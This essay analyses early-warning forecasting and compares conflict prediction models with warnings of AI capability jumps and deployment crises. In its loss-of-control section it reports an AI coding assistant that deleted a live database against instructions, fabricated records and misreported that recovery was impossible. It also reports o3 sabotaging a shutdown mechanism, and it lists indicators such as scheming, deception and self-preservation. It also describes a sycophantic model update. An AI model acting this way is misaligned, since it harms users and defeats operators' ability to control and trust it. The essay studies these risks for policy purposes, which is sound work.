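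Most models stay on trend, however, and a developer of such models would have to respond about five months earlier with the larger margin than with the smaller one. If it spent those months running expensive safeguards on models that didn't need them, its staff would have a strong argument for reducing the margin. A developer that tested every month could cut the larger margin to about seven points, but no testing schedule would remove the part that covers a jump between one model and the next.

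### Raising the alarm without proof

Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model passed its threshold for help with weapons. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

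It is hard to say whether these were false alarms. The Task Force could wait two years and see whether a country had collapsed, but a company that adds safeguards never finds out what would have happened without them. Further tests might show that the model had the ability, but could not easily rule it out.

The drawbacks of such filters are easier to estimate. In a paper from early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that an experimental version increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24 percent. The extra computing is expensive for a company with millions of users, but users could still do nearly everything they had done before.

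Mueller and Rauh's formula helps explain why a company might accept that cost on weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of a model could do $100 billion of damage, and that filters costing $200 million would prevent half of it. The filters would be worthwhile if the chance of such misuse were above 0.4 percent. Withholding the model as well would prevent the other half but cost another $10 billion in lost sales, so it would make sense only above 20 percent. A developer who put the chance at 2 percent should install the filters and release the model. One forecast can therefore have several cutoffs, lower for cheap precautions and higher for drastic steps.

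The cutoff should also be lower when a mistake is hard to reverse. A company can add filters after release if it runs the model on its own computers. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, others can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The Singapore Consensus estimates that such open models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A company planning to publish a model would have good reason to act on weaker evidence than one that keeps control of it.

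Anthropic's most recent alarm depended on a forecast. On 10 November 2026, days after METR published its assessment, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if it either observes the acceleration or expects it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

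An alarm can come earlier if expectations are allowed to trigger it, but this one came about four months late if Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible. To judge such a forecast properly, outsiders would need to know how likely Anthropic thought the acceleration was and when it expected it to happen.

Developers' tests have also missed things because models saturated them, as Mythos Preview did with the hacking benchmark Cybench. An alarm based on Cybench would have gone off, but it would not have distinguished the model from a slightly weaker one. Nor could Cybench have raised a second, more serious alarm for any later model.

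The precautions of May 2025 look like a fairly small burden compared with these misses. The comparison would be different if developers had halted their main products in response, or if they raised so many alarms that staff began to ignore them. There have been too few alarms to measure either effect, and the record is biased because companies decide which near misses to publish.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

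Outsiders could more easily judge a developer's cutoffs if they knew how much risk the developer would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerable level of risk. Many described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without saying how to measure them.

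The Task Force's cutoff was a probability, so King and Zeng could calculate that it implied a miss was 60 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold described as "severe" doesn't allow that calculation. Two people at the same company could also apply such a threshold to the same test results, disagree about whether to raise the alarm, and both claim to be following the policy.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The section on risk tolerance and risk indicators had a median of 17 percent. Companies also had the least to learn from each other in this area, since a framework combining the best practice of all 12 on every criterion would have scored only 39 percent, compared with 75 percent on governance. The reviewers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing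 the risks of frontier AI may still need to be developed.

The scores call for some caution because one of the reviewers had helped write the scheme that the criteria follow, and because a company may do more or less than it commits to in its framework. The reviewers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But their complaint about discretion doesn't depend on the scoring. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to competitors' models. Under a relative standard, a company could decide that a dangerous ability no longer required an alarm because a rival had already released a model with it.

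## How much time a warning gives

Officials need a warning early enough to act on and some idea of when the event will come. The Task Force's model gave at least two years' notice but very little idea of the date. AI forecasters mostly need to know when a jump will come, since they already know which companies to watch.

### Why the 2010 model forecasts where and not when

Goldstone and colleagues repeated their analysis with data from one year and from four years before each onset. The model was slightly more accurate one year ahead than two. Four years ahead, it still classified about 75 percent of cases correctly, compared with about 82 percent at two years. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so doubling the lead time from two years to four reduced the model's advantage over guessing by a little over a fifth.

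That is a strength for choosing which countries to watch, but it also suggests that the model picked up little that changes as a crisis approaches. If a doctor could identify future heart-attack patients almost as well from four-year-old records as from last year's, the records would probably reflect lasting risks such as smoking. The doctor would know which patients were at risk but not when their heart attacks were likely.

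This is partly because the matched design never compared a country with itself in an earlier year. The weights therefore help explain why one African country collapsed in 1969 when its neighbours didn't, but not why it collapsed then rather than in 1965.

After countries entered the top tenth for risk, the onsets of crises were spread over the following decade, much as they would be if the yearly risk were constant. Most did not come in the first year or two, so entering the top tenth did not mean that a crisis was close. Worldwide, almost half of these countries broke down within five years, and about 40 percent of those still stable broke down in the next five. The wait was shorter in Africa and East Asia, where almost 70 percent broke down within five years.

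Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested timing more directly. They fitted models of the form

risk of onset next year = a + c<sub>i</sub> + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where c<sub>i</sub> is a constant for each country, which is high if the country has often fought before, and each x is a condition that can change from year to year. They then forecast the years 1996 to 2014 with and without the constants. The table gives the AUROC for civil war.

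| Information used | With country constants | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall (Africa only) | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Aid and income shocks, with institutions | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Economic and political conditions, as in the 2010 model | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Counts of news events, with economic and political data | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Counts of conflict words in the news | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| News topics | 0.87 | 0.82 |
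| Nothing but the country | 0.81 | 0.46 |

A forecaster who knew only which countries had fought before would have scored 0.81, slightly higher than one using the kind of data the Task Force used. Without the constants, forecasts from that kind of data scored 0.64, a little better than guessing.

A model can even show the risk of war falling as war approaches. Democracies have fewer civil wars than other countries, but Mueller and Rauh found that a country's democracy score tends to rise before a war, so a simple model based on that score would make this mistake. *Fragility in the data* (Mueller 2018) reports a similar fault in the widely used Fragile States Index, which fell in three of four Arab countries before the 2011 uprisings.

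### Looking for signs that change faster

To predict when fighting will start, forecasters have to add indicators that change over time. A trigger, such as an assassination or a stolen election, may come only days before the fighting. Some researchers also look for accelerators, which are events that build up over weeks or months, such as a series of clashes between protesters and police. Signs that appear closer to the fighting predict its date more precisely but leave less time to respond.

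One approach is to count events in news reports. Software uses dictionaries of verbs and actors to turn the reports into records of who did what to whom. In the table above, such counts did little better on timing than the Task Force's kind of data. They did better on smaller conflicts, with at least 25 deaths a year, where the AUROC fell only from 0.70 to 0.68 without the constants. But some of the recorded events may be the first stages of the fighting itself, which would leave officials little time.

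Another approach is to count words. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux searched more than 60 million pages of newspapers for words linked to tension and found that they helped predict conflicts weeks ahead. The table's poor score for conflict words is a little unfair to this method because Mueller and Rauh averaged the word counts over a whole year.

Mueller and Rauh's own method uses all the text. An algorithm went through 700,000 articles and grouped words that tend to appear together into 15 topics, such as the economy, sport or the courts. The researchers then calculated each topic's yearly share of each country's news. Much of the forecasting power came from topics unrelated to violence. For example, reports about court proceedings became rarer before a conflict, which an event coder looking for threats and attacks would have missed.

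The score of 0.82 probably overstates how well news topics predict timing, because removing the constants does not remove every lasting difference between countries. A country whose news always has many stories about soldiers will get a high risk rating every year.

### How the monthly systems work

The newer public systems combine slow and fast indicators. PRIO and Uppsala University describe the design of VIEWS, and ACLED describes the design of CAST. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes the design of ConflictForecast.

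| System | Main inputs | How far ahead | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography, political institutions | 1 to 36 months | Expected deaths in conflicts involving a state, and the chance of passing set death tolls |
| CAST | Recent violence there and in neighbouring provinces, armed groups, peace agreements, infant mortality, political institutions | Six four-week periods | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, by province and country |
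| ConflictForecast | Past violence and 15 news topics | 3 or 12 months | Chance of violence, and its expected intensity |

ConflictForecast averages the results of many decision trees. A tree might first separate countries with recent violence from those without, and then divide the peaceful ones by how much of their news is about terrorism. The same model can therefore use past violence to forecast for one country and news to forecast for another. Its developers usually publish a forecast based on news alone in the first week of each month. They can publish the full version only after the latest death counts arrive, around the 20th.

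Frequent updates help most when a situation is already getting worse. Over one month in late 2025, VIEWS more than doubled its forecast of deaths in Sudan for 2026. PRIO reports that the system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Many of these countries are already at war, so this is again mostly a test of predicting where conflict will occur rather than when it will start.

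The forecasts can also rely too much on the past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where the VIEWS forecast closely resembled the previous year's violence. VIEWS predicted that 19 map squares would each have more than seven deaths, but only seven did. The rival method proposed in the paper predicted eight, but a single example is weak evidence for either method.

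### The hard problem

Recent violence is by far the best predictor of more violence. In their later paper on conflict prevention, Mueller and Rauh found that almost 90 percent of outbreaks came within two years of the country's previous violence. In the month after fighting stopped, the risk of it restarting was close to 40 percent. After ten years of peace, the risk was about 0.2 percent a month. They call predicting outbreaks after a long peace the hard problem.

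They forecast outbreaks one month ahead from February 2005 to August 2020 and calculated the AUROC separately for countries that had been at peace for ten years:

| Information used | All outbreaks | After ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In peaceful countries, forecasts based on past violence were barely better than guessing, and all the useful information came from the news, although news appears to add nothing if you look only at the middle column. Adding the kind of variables the Task Force used did not consistently improve the forecasts.

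In peaceful countries, the AUROC for predicting an outbreak at any time in the next year was 0.73. There were too few such outbreaks to show a clear difference from 0.79. News may therefore be more useful for identifying a dangerous period than for predicting the date of an outbreak.

An AUROC of 0.79 still produces many false alarms when the event is this rare. Mueller and colleagues report that for armed conflict in the next 12 months, ConflictForecast can catch more than half of all onsets with a precision above 80 percent. For countries that have had five years of peace, it catches about 20 percent of onsets with a precision of about 20 percent. For every ten onsets in these countries, it would catch about two and raise about eight false alarms.

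More detailed data may not solve the problem. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2019) used unusually rich local data on Colombia and Indonesia, but its models still predicted new outbreaks poorly. Hegre and colleagues point out that severe tension can last a long time before it turns violent, so the best single forecast for a tense but peaceful country is usually zero deaths. This is one reason they asked entrants in their contest to forecast a range of death tolls.

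AI jumps are more like these first outbreaks than like renewed wars. They are rare, and an earlier jump by the same company is little help in predicting when the next will come. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next models stayed about as far above the old trend as it was, without clearly jumping again.

### The two months before Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. The earlier trend on the company's own capability index implied a gain of about two points in that time, but the new model gained about eight. On 6 April, an outsider who had only the scores of released models would have had no reason to expect the larger gain.

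Anthropic's staff were in a better position. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so the company may already have been training Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.6. It also had the early version of the model, which Epoch AI found to be close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. That put the early version about three months ahead of trend, compared with seven months for the version Anthropic's partners received.

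Tests on the early version would therefore have given a weak warning. If Anthropic had set an alarm at three months ahead of trend, the early version might barely have set it off. An alarm set at six months would probably not have gone off until the stronger version. Epoch AI gives no date for the early version, so it is unclear how many weeks of notice the lower alarm would have provided. Signals from inside the training run might have come sooner, but nobody has shown that they work for an ability as complex as hacking.

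Outsiders took longer to establish what had happened, partly because of the early confusion over versions and saturated tests. Epoch AI published its estimate of the jump on 11 June, 65 days after partners received the model and two days after Anthropic released the next generation. Those 65 days were slightly longer than the interval between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

### Time between the first model and the rest

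For everyone except the developer, most of the usable time came after the jump. At first only Anthropic and its partners had a model as good as Mythos Preview, and a bank mainly needs to fix its systems before criminals can use one. The bank's lead time runs from the day it learns of the jump to the day such a model becomes widely available.

| What ends the interval | Time from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|
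| Anthropic releases a model of the same class for general use | 63 days |
| A rival three months ahead of trend catches up | about 4 months |
| A rival on the old trend catches up | about 7 months (3 to 13) |
| Open-weight models catch up | about 3 to 12 months |

The first interval lasted nine weeks, ending on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Partners could do a lot in that time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into one's own systems) in under three weeks. Companies outside the programme heard the same warning on 7 April but could not use the model to search their own code.

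The two intervals for rivals are projections from Epoch AI's estimates. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, a company that stays on trend should match it after seven months, in November 2026. A company that keeps GPT-5.5's three-month lead over the trend should match it after about four months, in August. The 90 percent interval for Mythos Preview's lead is wide, and puts the date for the on-trend company anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

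Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most for misuse. The range in the table is the Singapore Consensus estimate, which covers many abilities. The lag in hacking may be different, and it may be shorter for finding software flaws. Epoch AI cites a startup, AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it.

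None of this time would be available if a developer kept its jump secret. Its rivals would keep improving at the same rate, and banks would learn of the danger only when the second or third company released its model.

### Does one jump make another more likely?

In the Task Force's model, armed conflict in four or more bordering states greatly raised a country's odds of instability, though by how much was very uncertain. CAST also uses recent violence in neighbouring provinces as a predictor. For an AI developer, the equivalent of neighbours would be competitors. A jump by one developer probably makes jumps by the others more likely, because they learn that the advance is possible, hire people who worked on it and try to copy the method. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its main rivals had their own within months.

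This indicator would be more useful for timing than compute or revenue because it changes on a known date. For AI, the threshold would have to be a jump by one rival. Goldstone and colleagues tried several ways of counting neighbours at war and got the best results by separating countries with four or more from the rest. With about five frontier developers, a threshold of four would trigger a warning only after all of a company's rivals had jumped.

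Two companies' models may also jump in capability at nearly the same time because the companies have the same new chips or are working on the same idea. GPT-5.5 was ahead of trend too, and Epoch AI had scores for it by early June, probably too soon for OpenAI to have learned much from Mythos Preview. The first jump is still a useful warning of the second, even if it didn't cause it. But if the two share a cause, the second may follow within weeks and leave hardly any time to prepare.

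Nobody has enough cases to estimate an odds ratio for AI. Forecasters could start by recording when each other developer passes Mythos Preview's April score on Epoch AI's cyber index, and whether that happens sooner than the developer's earlier trend implied.

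## Warning of crises in deployed AI systems

Harm from AI systems already in use is much more common than capability jumps, and public databases list thousands of examples. But forecasters first need to separate crises from the everyday failures that fill those databases.

A deployment crisis has to involve serious harm or loss of service, so coders need a numerical threshold for "serious", like the 1,000 deaths in the Task Force's definition of civil war. An early version of New York's AI safety law set the threshold at death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final version uses California's categories instead, such as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. A threshold as high as the early version's would probably leave forecasters with too few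 cases, as the Task Force found when it first defined state failure as total collapse. The public databases have the opposite problem, because they include very minor events.

### How the databases count

The two best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help build, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is largely automated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

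| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Actual harm ("incidents") and events that could plausibly lead to it ("hazards") |
| Where reports come from | Mostly news articles that contributors submit | A commercial news feed |
| Who classifies them | Human editors | Language models |
| Latest total | Entries numbered up to 1,618 (end of July 2026) | About 18,935 (10 November 2026) |

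The OECD total is almost 12 times as large, partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37 percent of its entries in spring 2026. One hazard from November is a German official's prediction that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The monitor also splits some events into several entries, because its software groups articles within a four-day window and may treat a later article as a new event. Some of its incidents are very small, such as Anthropic's Claude deleting lecture notes that a law professor later recovered.

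The smaller database is more selective, but its totals depend on what its editors have time to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and Atherton counted 108 for the following three months. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, and the count then rose to 148 for May to July. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos and then searched the local press for older cases. That search accounts for more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

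### Why more incidents may not mean more danger

An event has to pass through a series of filters before it appears in either database, and Mengesha and colleagues list six. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell a reporter or an editor. The database must then pick up the report and classify it as fitting the definition. If half of the events that reached each filter passed it, the database would record one event in 64. If journalists then became more interested in AI and three-quarters passed the reporting filter, the count would rise by 50 percent with no change in the amount of harm.

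The filters also let some kinds of harm through more readily than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user is likely to get through, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, even if it harms far more people.

Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology to separate changes in danger from changes in use. An analyst specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure separately. Their main example is conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

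| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking help | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Someone counting entries would conclude that the problem had grown almost tenfold, even though the risk per conversation had apparently fallen by nearly half. Total harm and risk per conversation both matter, but they call for different responses.

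The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot. The true rates may also be lower, because OpenAI measured harmful responses on especially challenging conversations. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. They also note that their method compares whole periods and would miss a sudden rise that reversed within one. Annual figures could therefore miss a crisis that lasts a few days.

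New reporting laws may not provide much more public data. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require those authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law does not require public disclosure either.

Near misses would give forecasters more cases without anyone being hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. Automated monitoring alone would not be enough. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38 percent of incidents.

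Sidhu and colleagues treat forecasting AI incidents as an open problem. Researchers already forecast incidents in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, but work on AI incidents has mostly looked for causes and patterns in past cases. Extending a trend might give a fair estimate of next quarter's voice-cloning scams, because there were many last quarter. It would be much less useful for predicting the first serious failure of a product that had seemed safe, a problem similar to predicting war after a long peace.

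### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

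According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had a warning before the launch, when some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway. The standard test results looked good, users in a trial liked the update, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy.

User approval was a particularly bad indicator here because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, then took it as a sign that the model was ready. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company had given too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up ratings.

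Outsiders could not have known about the testers' doubts, and the incident record would not have warned them either. The AI Incident Database now includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update. The allegation concerns an earlier version of the model, but a prompt entry might have drawn attention to the same kind of behaviour. Editors added it between May and July 2026, more than a year after the update.

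### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network X, where users can ask it to create or alter images in public. In the last week of 2025, many users asked it to undress real people in photographs. A study by the research group AI Forensics, described in Computer Weekly, drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

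The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), first contacted X on 5 January and, The National (2026) reported, gave it until 9 January to explain how it would protect users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, after also receiving reports of sexualised images of children. Late on 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). That was 20 days after AI Forensics' study period began.

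Outsiders could measure this harm because Grok posted its images in public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have taken a similar sample of ChatGPT conversations. The images AI Forensics counted were already harming people, so its study could detect the crisis early but not forecast it. A daily count of such images might have prompted action a week or two sooner.

A better indicator would have been available before the launch. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. A missing assessment would be a yes-or-no warning sign, although a company could complete one carelessly.

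It is also unclear when this crisis ended. The AI Incident Database lists a case from 30 January in which Grok reportedly generated images after users asked it to "unredact" photographs of women and children from the Epstein files. A coder could count that as a new incident or as part of the same one. The Task Force merged events that were close together, which would favour counting a single episode.

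### A warning scale from intelligence work

The most developed proposal for warning of one kind of deployment crisis, loss of control, comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts Indications and Warning, a method US intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking (the indicators), then look for evidence that it is happening (the indications).

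Loss of control here means that an AI system has departed from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The framework has seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown;
- acquiring resources or access without permission;
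- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere;
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour after release.

The evidence then determines a warning level:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings on the same indicator |
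| 3 | A consistent pattern across products, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and harm is occurring at scale |

The framework's leading example shows how hard these levels are to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this pattern to three indicators: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. Finding all three in one case, with concealment and measurable harm, points to Level 4, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which points to Level 2.

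The right level depends on whether a case must meet all the Level 4 conditions or only one, and the wording allows either reading. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the framework's creators says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The deletion was reversible, so this test would keep it below Level 4. Two careful analysts could therefore rate the same well-documented event two levels apart. They could also disagree about words such as "isolated" and "widespread", which have no numerical thresholds.

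Even with numbers, the scale would need to account for how much people use AI. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. If people gave AI agents twice as much work in July, the agents may have been no less reliable. Analysts could instead set Level 3 at, say, ten confirmed incidents per million tasks in at least two companies' products.

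The framework also has no comparison cases like the stable countries from which the Task Force learned how often its warning signs led to nothing. Its evidence consists of cases in which the worrying behaviour appeared. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, but nobody has worked out how often models that do this in a laboratory go on to escape control in use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no hard evidence of AI's potential for full loss of control. With no full loss of control on record, nobody can calculate a hit rate or measure how much lead time Level 3 gives before Level 5.

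The levels also mix warning signs with the harm they are meant to warn about. Measurable harm is one of the conditions for Level 4, so an official who waits for that level may not act until the crisis has begun. Forecasters would do better to define the outcome separately from the warning signs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by its severity and persistence, which could be a starting point.

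Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based the framework on closed-door discussions, expert interviews and crisis exercises, to give policymakers a shared vocabulary. They take no position on the current level. The seven indicators could still serve as a checklist for analysts already watching a risky system, but officials can't yet use the levels to estimate how likely a crisis is.

### An illustrative study of product launches

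Forecasters could study more ordinary crises with a case-control design like the Task Force's. The design below is an illustration in which all the numbers are invented.

The unit of analysis would be a launch, meaning a new model, update or feature that reaches at least a million people. A launch would count as a crisis if, within 90 days, the developer withdrew or restricted the product because of harm, a regulator opened a formal investigation into harm, or the service failed for a full day. Both the GPT-4o update and the Grok images would qualify. The rule is imperfect because it might miss a launch if the company ignored complaints, but would count one if the company reacted quickly.

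For each case, researchers would choose as controls three launches from the same six months that involved similar products with similar numbers of users and had no crisis within 90 days. Updates to the same product would make especially good controls. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, and most did not have to be withdrawn. Unlike the Task Force's controls, these launches should not have to stay trouble-free for years afterwards.

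They would then compare what was known on launch day:

| Indicator | Who has the record |
|---|---|
| Whether any tester objected | Developer |
| How many harms on a fixed list the developer tested for | Developer, sometimes public |
| Whether the developer updated its risk assessment | Developer, and sometimes a regulator |
| Share of users who received the product on the first day | Developer |
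| Complaints about the previous version per million users | Developer, partly public |

Suppose the researchers found 40 crises and 120 controls, and that testers had objected before 20 of the crises and 24 of the controls. The odds ratio would be

(20/20) / (24/96) = 4

A calculation that ignores the matching would give a 95 percent interval of about 1.9 to 8.6. With ten crises and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.9 to 18, and the researchers could not rule out that objections were unrelated to crises. Forty crises would support a model with about four indicators, under the rule of ten events per weight.

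Even a good indicator would produce mostly false alarms. If one launch in 100 led to a crisis, only about 2.5 percent of launches with an objection would lead to one. A risk that size might justify releasing a product to a small group first, but would rarely justify cancelling it.

If one launch in 100 led to a crisis, 40 crises would come from about 4,000 launches. Researchers would need detailed records for only 160 of them, but they would still need a list of every launch, with its date and number of users. Mengesha and colleagues note that such usage data are not public for most kinds of AI harm.

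The incident databases could help researchers find cases but would supply few of the indicators. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database reliably records basic facts such as the date and the company involved, but that most entries lack the optional fields on causes and types of harm. Language models can fill in some of these fields, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. But classification cannot recover what a developer knew before launch if the news reports never mentioned it.

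Relying on public accounts would also bias the study. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts because the update had gone wrong, and companies have little reason to publish doubts about launches that went well. Researchers using only published accounts would find objections before many crises and almost none before the successful launches used as controls, even if testers object to half of all launches. To avoid this bias, developers would have to record objections at every launch and let researchers see the records, including those for successful launches.

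## What happens after a warning is given

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. Governments have similarly failed to act on many warnings of war. A forecast can help prevent harm only if someone believes it, has the power to act on it and knows what action would help.

### Why warnings of conflict lead to nothing

Officials seem to have used forecasts of state failure mostly to decide which countries to watch. The CIA's journal reported in 2012 that the models had helped to warn of crises but not to plan a response. More than a decade later, *Warning Without Response*, a New York University blog post by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, described much the same gap. It acknowledges a few successes but finds that even robust early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

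The best-known warning given in time came from an informant rather than a model. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN's peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters in New York about what the informant, a militia trainer, had told them. The trainer knew of orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital and suspected the purpose was to kill them. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons within 36 hours. UN officials refused permission because they thought a raid would exceed the mission's mandate, and told him to inform Rwanda's president instead. The genocide began on 7 April, 86 days after the cable.

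That warning was early and specific, so better forecasting would not have helped much. The peacekeepers lacked a clear mandate, and the political damage from a failed raid looked severe because 18 American soldiers had died in Somalia three months before the cable. Monnier and colleagues find the same obstacles today. Mandates are ambiguous, and nobody has agreed what should trigger a response. Responsibility is also split between institutions, so none is clearly at fault for ignoring a forecast.

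Officials also have good reason to doubt statistical forecasts. At the Task Force's precision of 7 percent, an official who followed ten flagged countries had a 48 percent chance of seeing none of them break down in the forecast year. Monnier and colleagues report that decision-makers typically ask for more data and more certainty before they act, but with events this rare, certainty usually comes only after the fighting starts.

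Many forecasts are also too general to act on. An official who learns that a country has factional politics and high infant mortality still doesn't know whether to send mediators, election monitors or money. Faster systems have a similar weakness, because they may detect the first violence without explaining its causes.

Donor governments bear the political burden of prevention early, while the benefits come later and mostly go to people in another country. Monnier and colleagues cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. If that is even roughly right, poor returns can't explain why donors spend so little. But such estimates depend on how often prevention works, which is very hard to measure.

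Donors have since cut their spending further. *Peace & Security Aid in Crisis*, a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, found that global non-military spending on peace and security was on course in 2025 to fall 34 percent below its 2021–2023 average. Donors were already spending three to five times as much on acute crises as on prevention. The cuts mainly reduce what governments can do after a warning, but some also affected the warnings. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network went offline for several months in 2025 after the US government halted foreign aid.

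### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

If officials act on a warning and prevent a war, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Suppose forecasters flag 100 countries that each have a 10 percent risk of breaking down. Without any help, about ten would break down, and the precision would be 10 percent. If governments respond to the warnings and prevent half of the breakdowns, the measured precision falls to 5 percent, even though the forecasts were no worse.

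Later forecasts can also suffer, because a model fitted to those results would underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are and might stop flagging the countries where help does the most good.

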